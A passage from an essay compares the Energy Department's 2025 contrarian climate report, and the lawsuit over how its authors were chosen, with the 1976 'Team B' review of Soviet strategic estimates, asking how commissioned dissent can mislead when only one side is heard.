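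Their report questions how severe global warming is. It takes contrarian positions on many subjects, including hurricanes and the effects of carbon dioxide on farming, according to Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025). The Energy Department published it on July 29, the day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Much of the EPA's power to regulate those gases rests on that finding. S&P Global reports that the EPA used the group's work to help justify the proposed repeal.

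Most specialists rejected the report. More than 85 climate scientists published a joint response of over 400 pages, which found it biased and full of errors. In September the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the government, issued their own assessment. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt* quotes the president of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who thought the Academies' assessment contrasted sharply with the work of the group that wrote the report. The Fund and the Union sued the government in August, so their description isn't impartial, but the scientists' response and the Academies' assessment don't depend on it.

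The lawsuit was about how the department had set up the group. A 1972 law requires committees that advise federal agencies to work openly and have a fairly balanced membership. The department argued that the group had only reviewed the literature. After the suit began, it disbanded the group and argued that the case was moot. At a later hearing, a government lawyer said the department was no longer contesting the merits of the claim under the 1972 law (quoted in E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that Judge William Young ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law. His ruling doesn't settle any climate question, and the department has noted that the report remains on the public record.

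The department said it wanted a less ideological conversation about climate science. Erin Murphy, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, told the journalist Friedman that emails released in the case showed political appointees passing instructions to the scientists to produce a "slanted" report. That is one side's interpretation of the emails, but the group's membership was lopsided whether or not it is correct.

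The five scientists were heavily outnumbered in their field, so recording their views would have been a proper use of a tool that protects small groups. They could have written a minority report to accompany the national assessment, so that readers could compare the two. Instead, the government dismissed the people writing the assessment and commissioned the dissent separately. Someone who read only the dissent would have no way to tell that most of the field disagreed.

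### Team B and caution in two directions

Half a century earlier, another group of officials had also invited outsiders to challenge a consensus, but in the opposite direction. Members of President Ford's intelligence advisory board thought the official estimates of Soviet nuclear strength were too reassuring. CIA director William Colby resisted their proposal for a competing analysis, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976. Three outside teams took part, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the team on Soviet objectives.

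Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), states that the team's members were "deliberately selected" from experts who took a more somber view of the threat. In twelve weeks they concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B reasonably complained that past estimates had been too low. In 1964 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which had dissented because it thought the estimate too low, had expected only 600 to 900. But Team B overcorrected. In CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that the errors always overstated the danger. For example, Team B predicted 500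 Backfire bombers by 1984, when the real number was 235. It even considered the lack of intelligence about one kind of Soviet anti-submarine weapon ominous. Garthoff had helped negotiate the arms control agreements that Team B distrusted, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but figures such as the bomber count don't depend on his opinion.

Whether Team B was cautious depends on which decision is being judged. It wanted more caution about trusting the Soviet Union, but its conclusions supported building more weapons, which people who feared an arms race thought reckless. The United States greatly expanded its forces in the 1980s, and *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment* discusses whether the exercise contributed to that. Garthoff thinks its direct effect on the official estimates was small, although it encouraged the Air Force's intelligence chiefs, who already held similar views. Arms Control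 Wonk (2012) places Team B at the turning point between estimates that were too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s.

Fear of China plays a similar role in the AI debate. A tool that records only whether people are worried would group those who want to race China with those who want a pause.

Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led Team B, saw it as a silenced minority that had finally been heard. In *Team B* (1986), he argues that scientists had dominated American nuclear strategy since the 1950s and had shut out people who disagreed with them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) describes some of the team's criticisms of intelligence analysis as still relevant. Supporters also fairly criticized how the agencies treated dissent. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the agencies had confined it to "little footnotes" until dissenters had recently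 won the right to set out their views in parallel text.

Wallop's remarks appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee approved of outside criticism but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" Team B's conclusions. It thought more highly of the two technical teams, whose discussions with the government's analysts involved give-and-take. Those teams dealt with narrower questions, such as missile accuracy, on which evidence was more likely to change someone's mind.

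Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to test a consensus should be made up of people who doubt it. A similar panel in 1962, he added, might have included people who doubted the "missile gap", the greatly exaggerated fear that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. His defense works only if officials commission both kinds of panel. An official who worries that estimates are too low has no obvious reason to invite people who think they are too high, so someone else would need the power to ask for that second panel. Garthoff thinks the country needed a more imaginative "Team C" in 1976. Ten years later, the Soviet Union had a leader who was trying to end the arms race.
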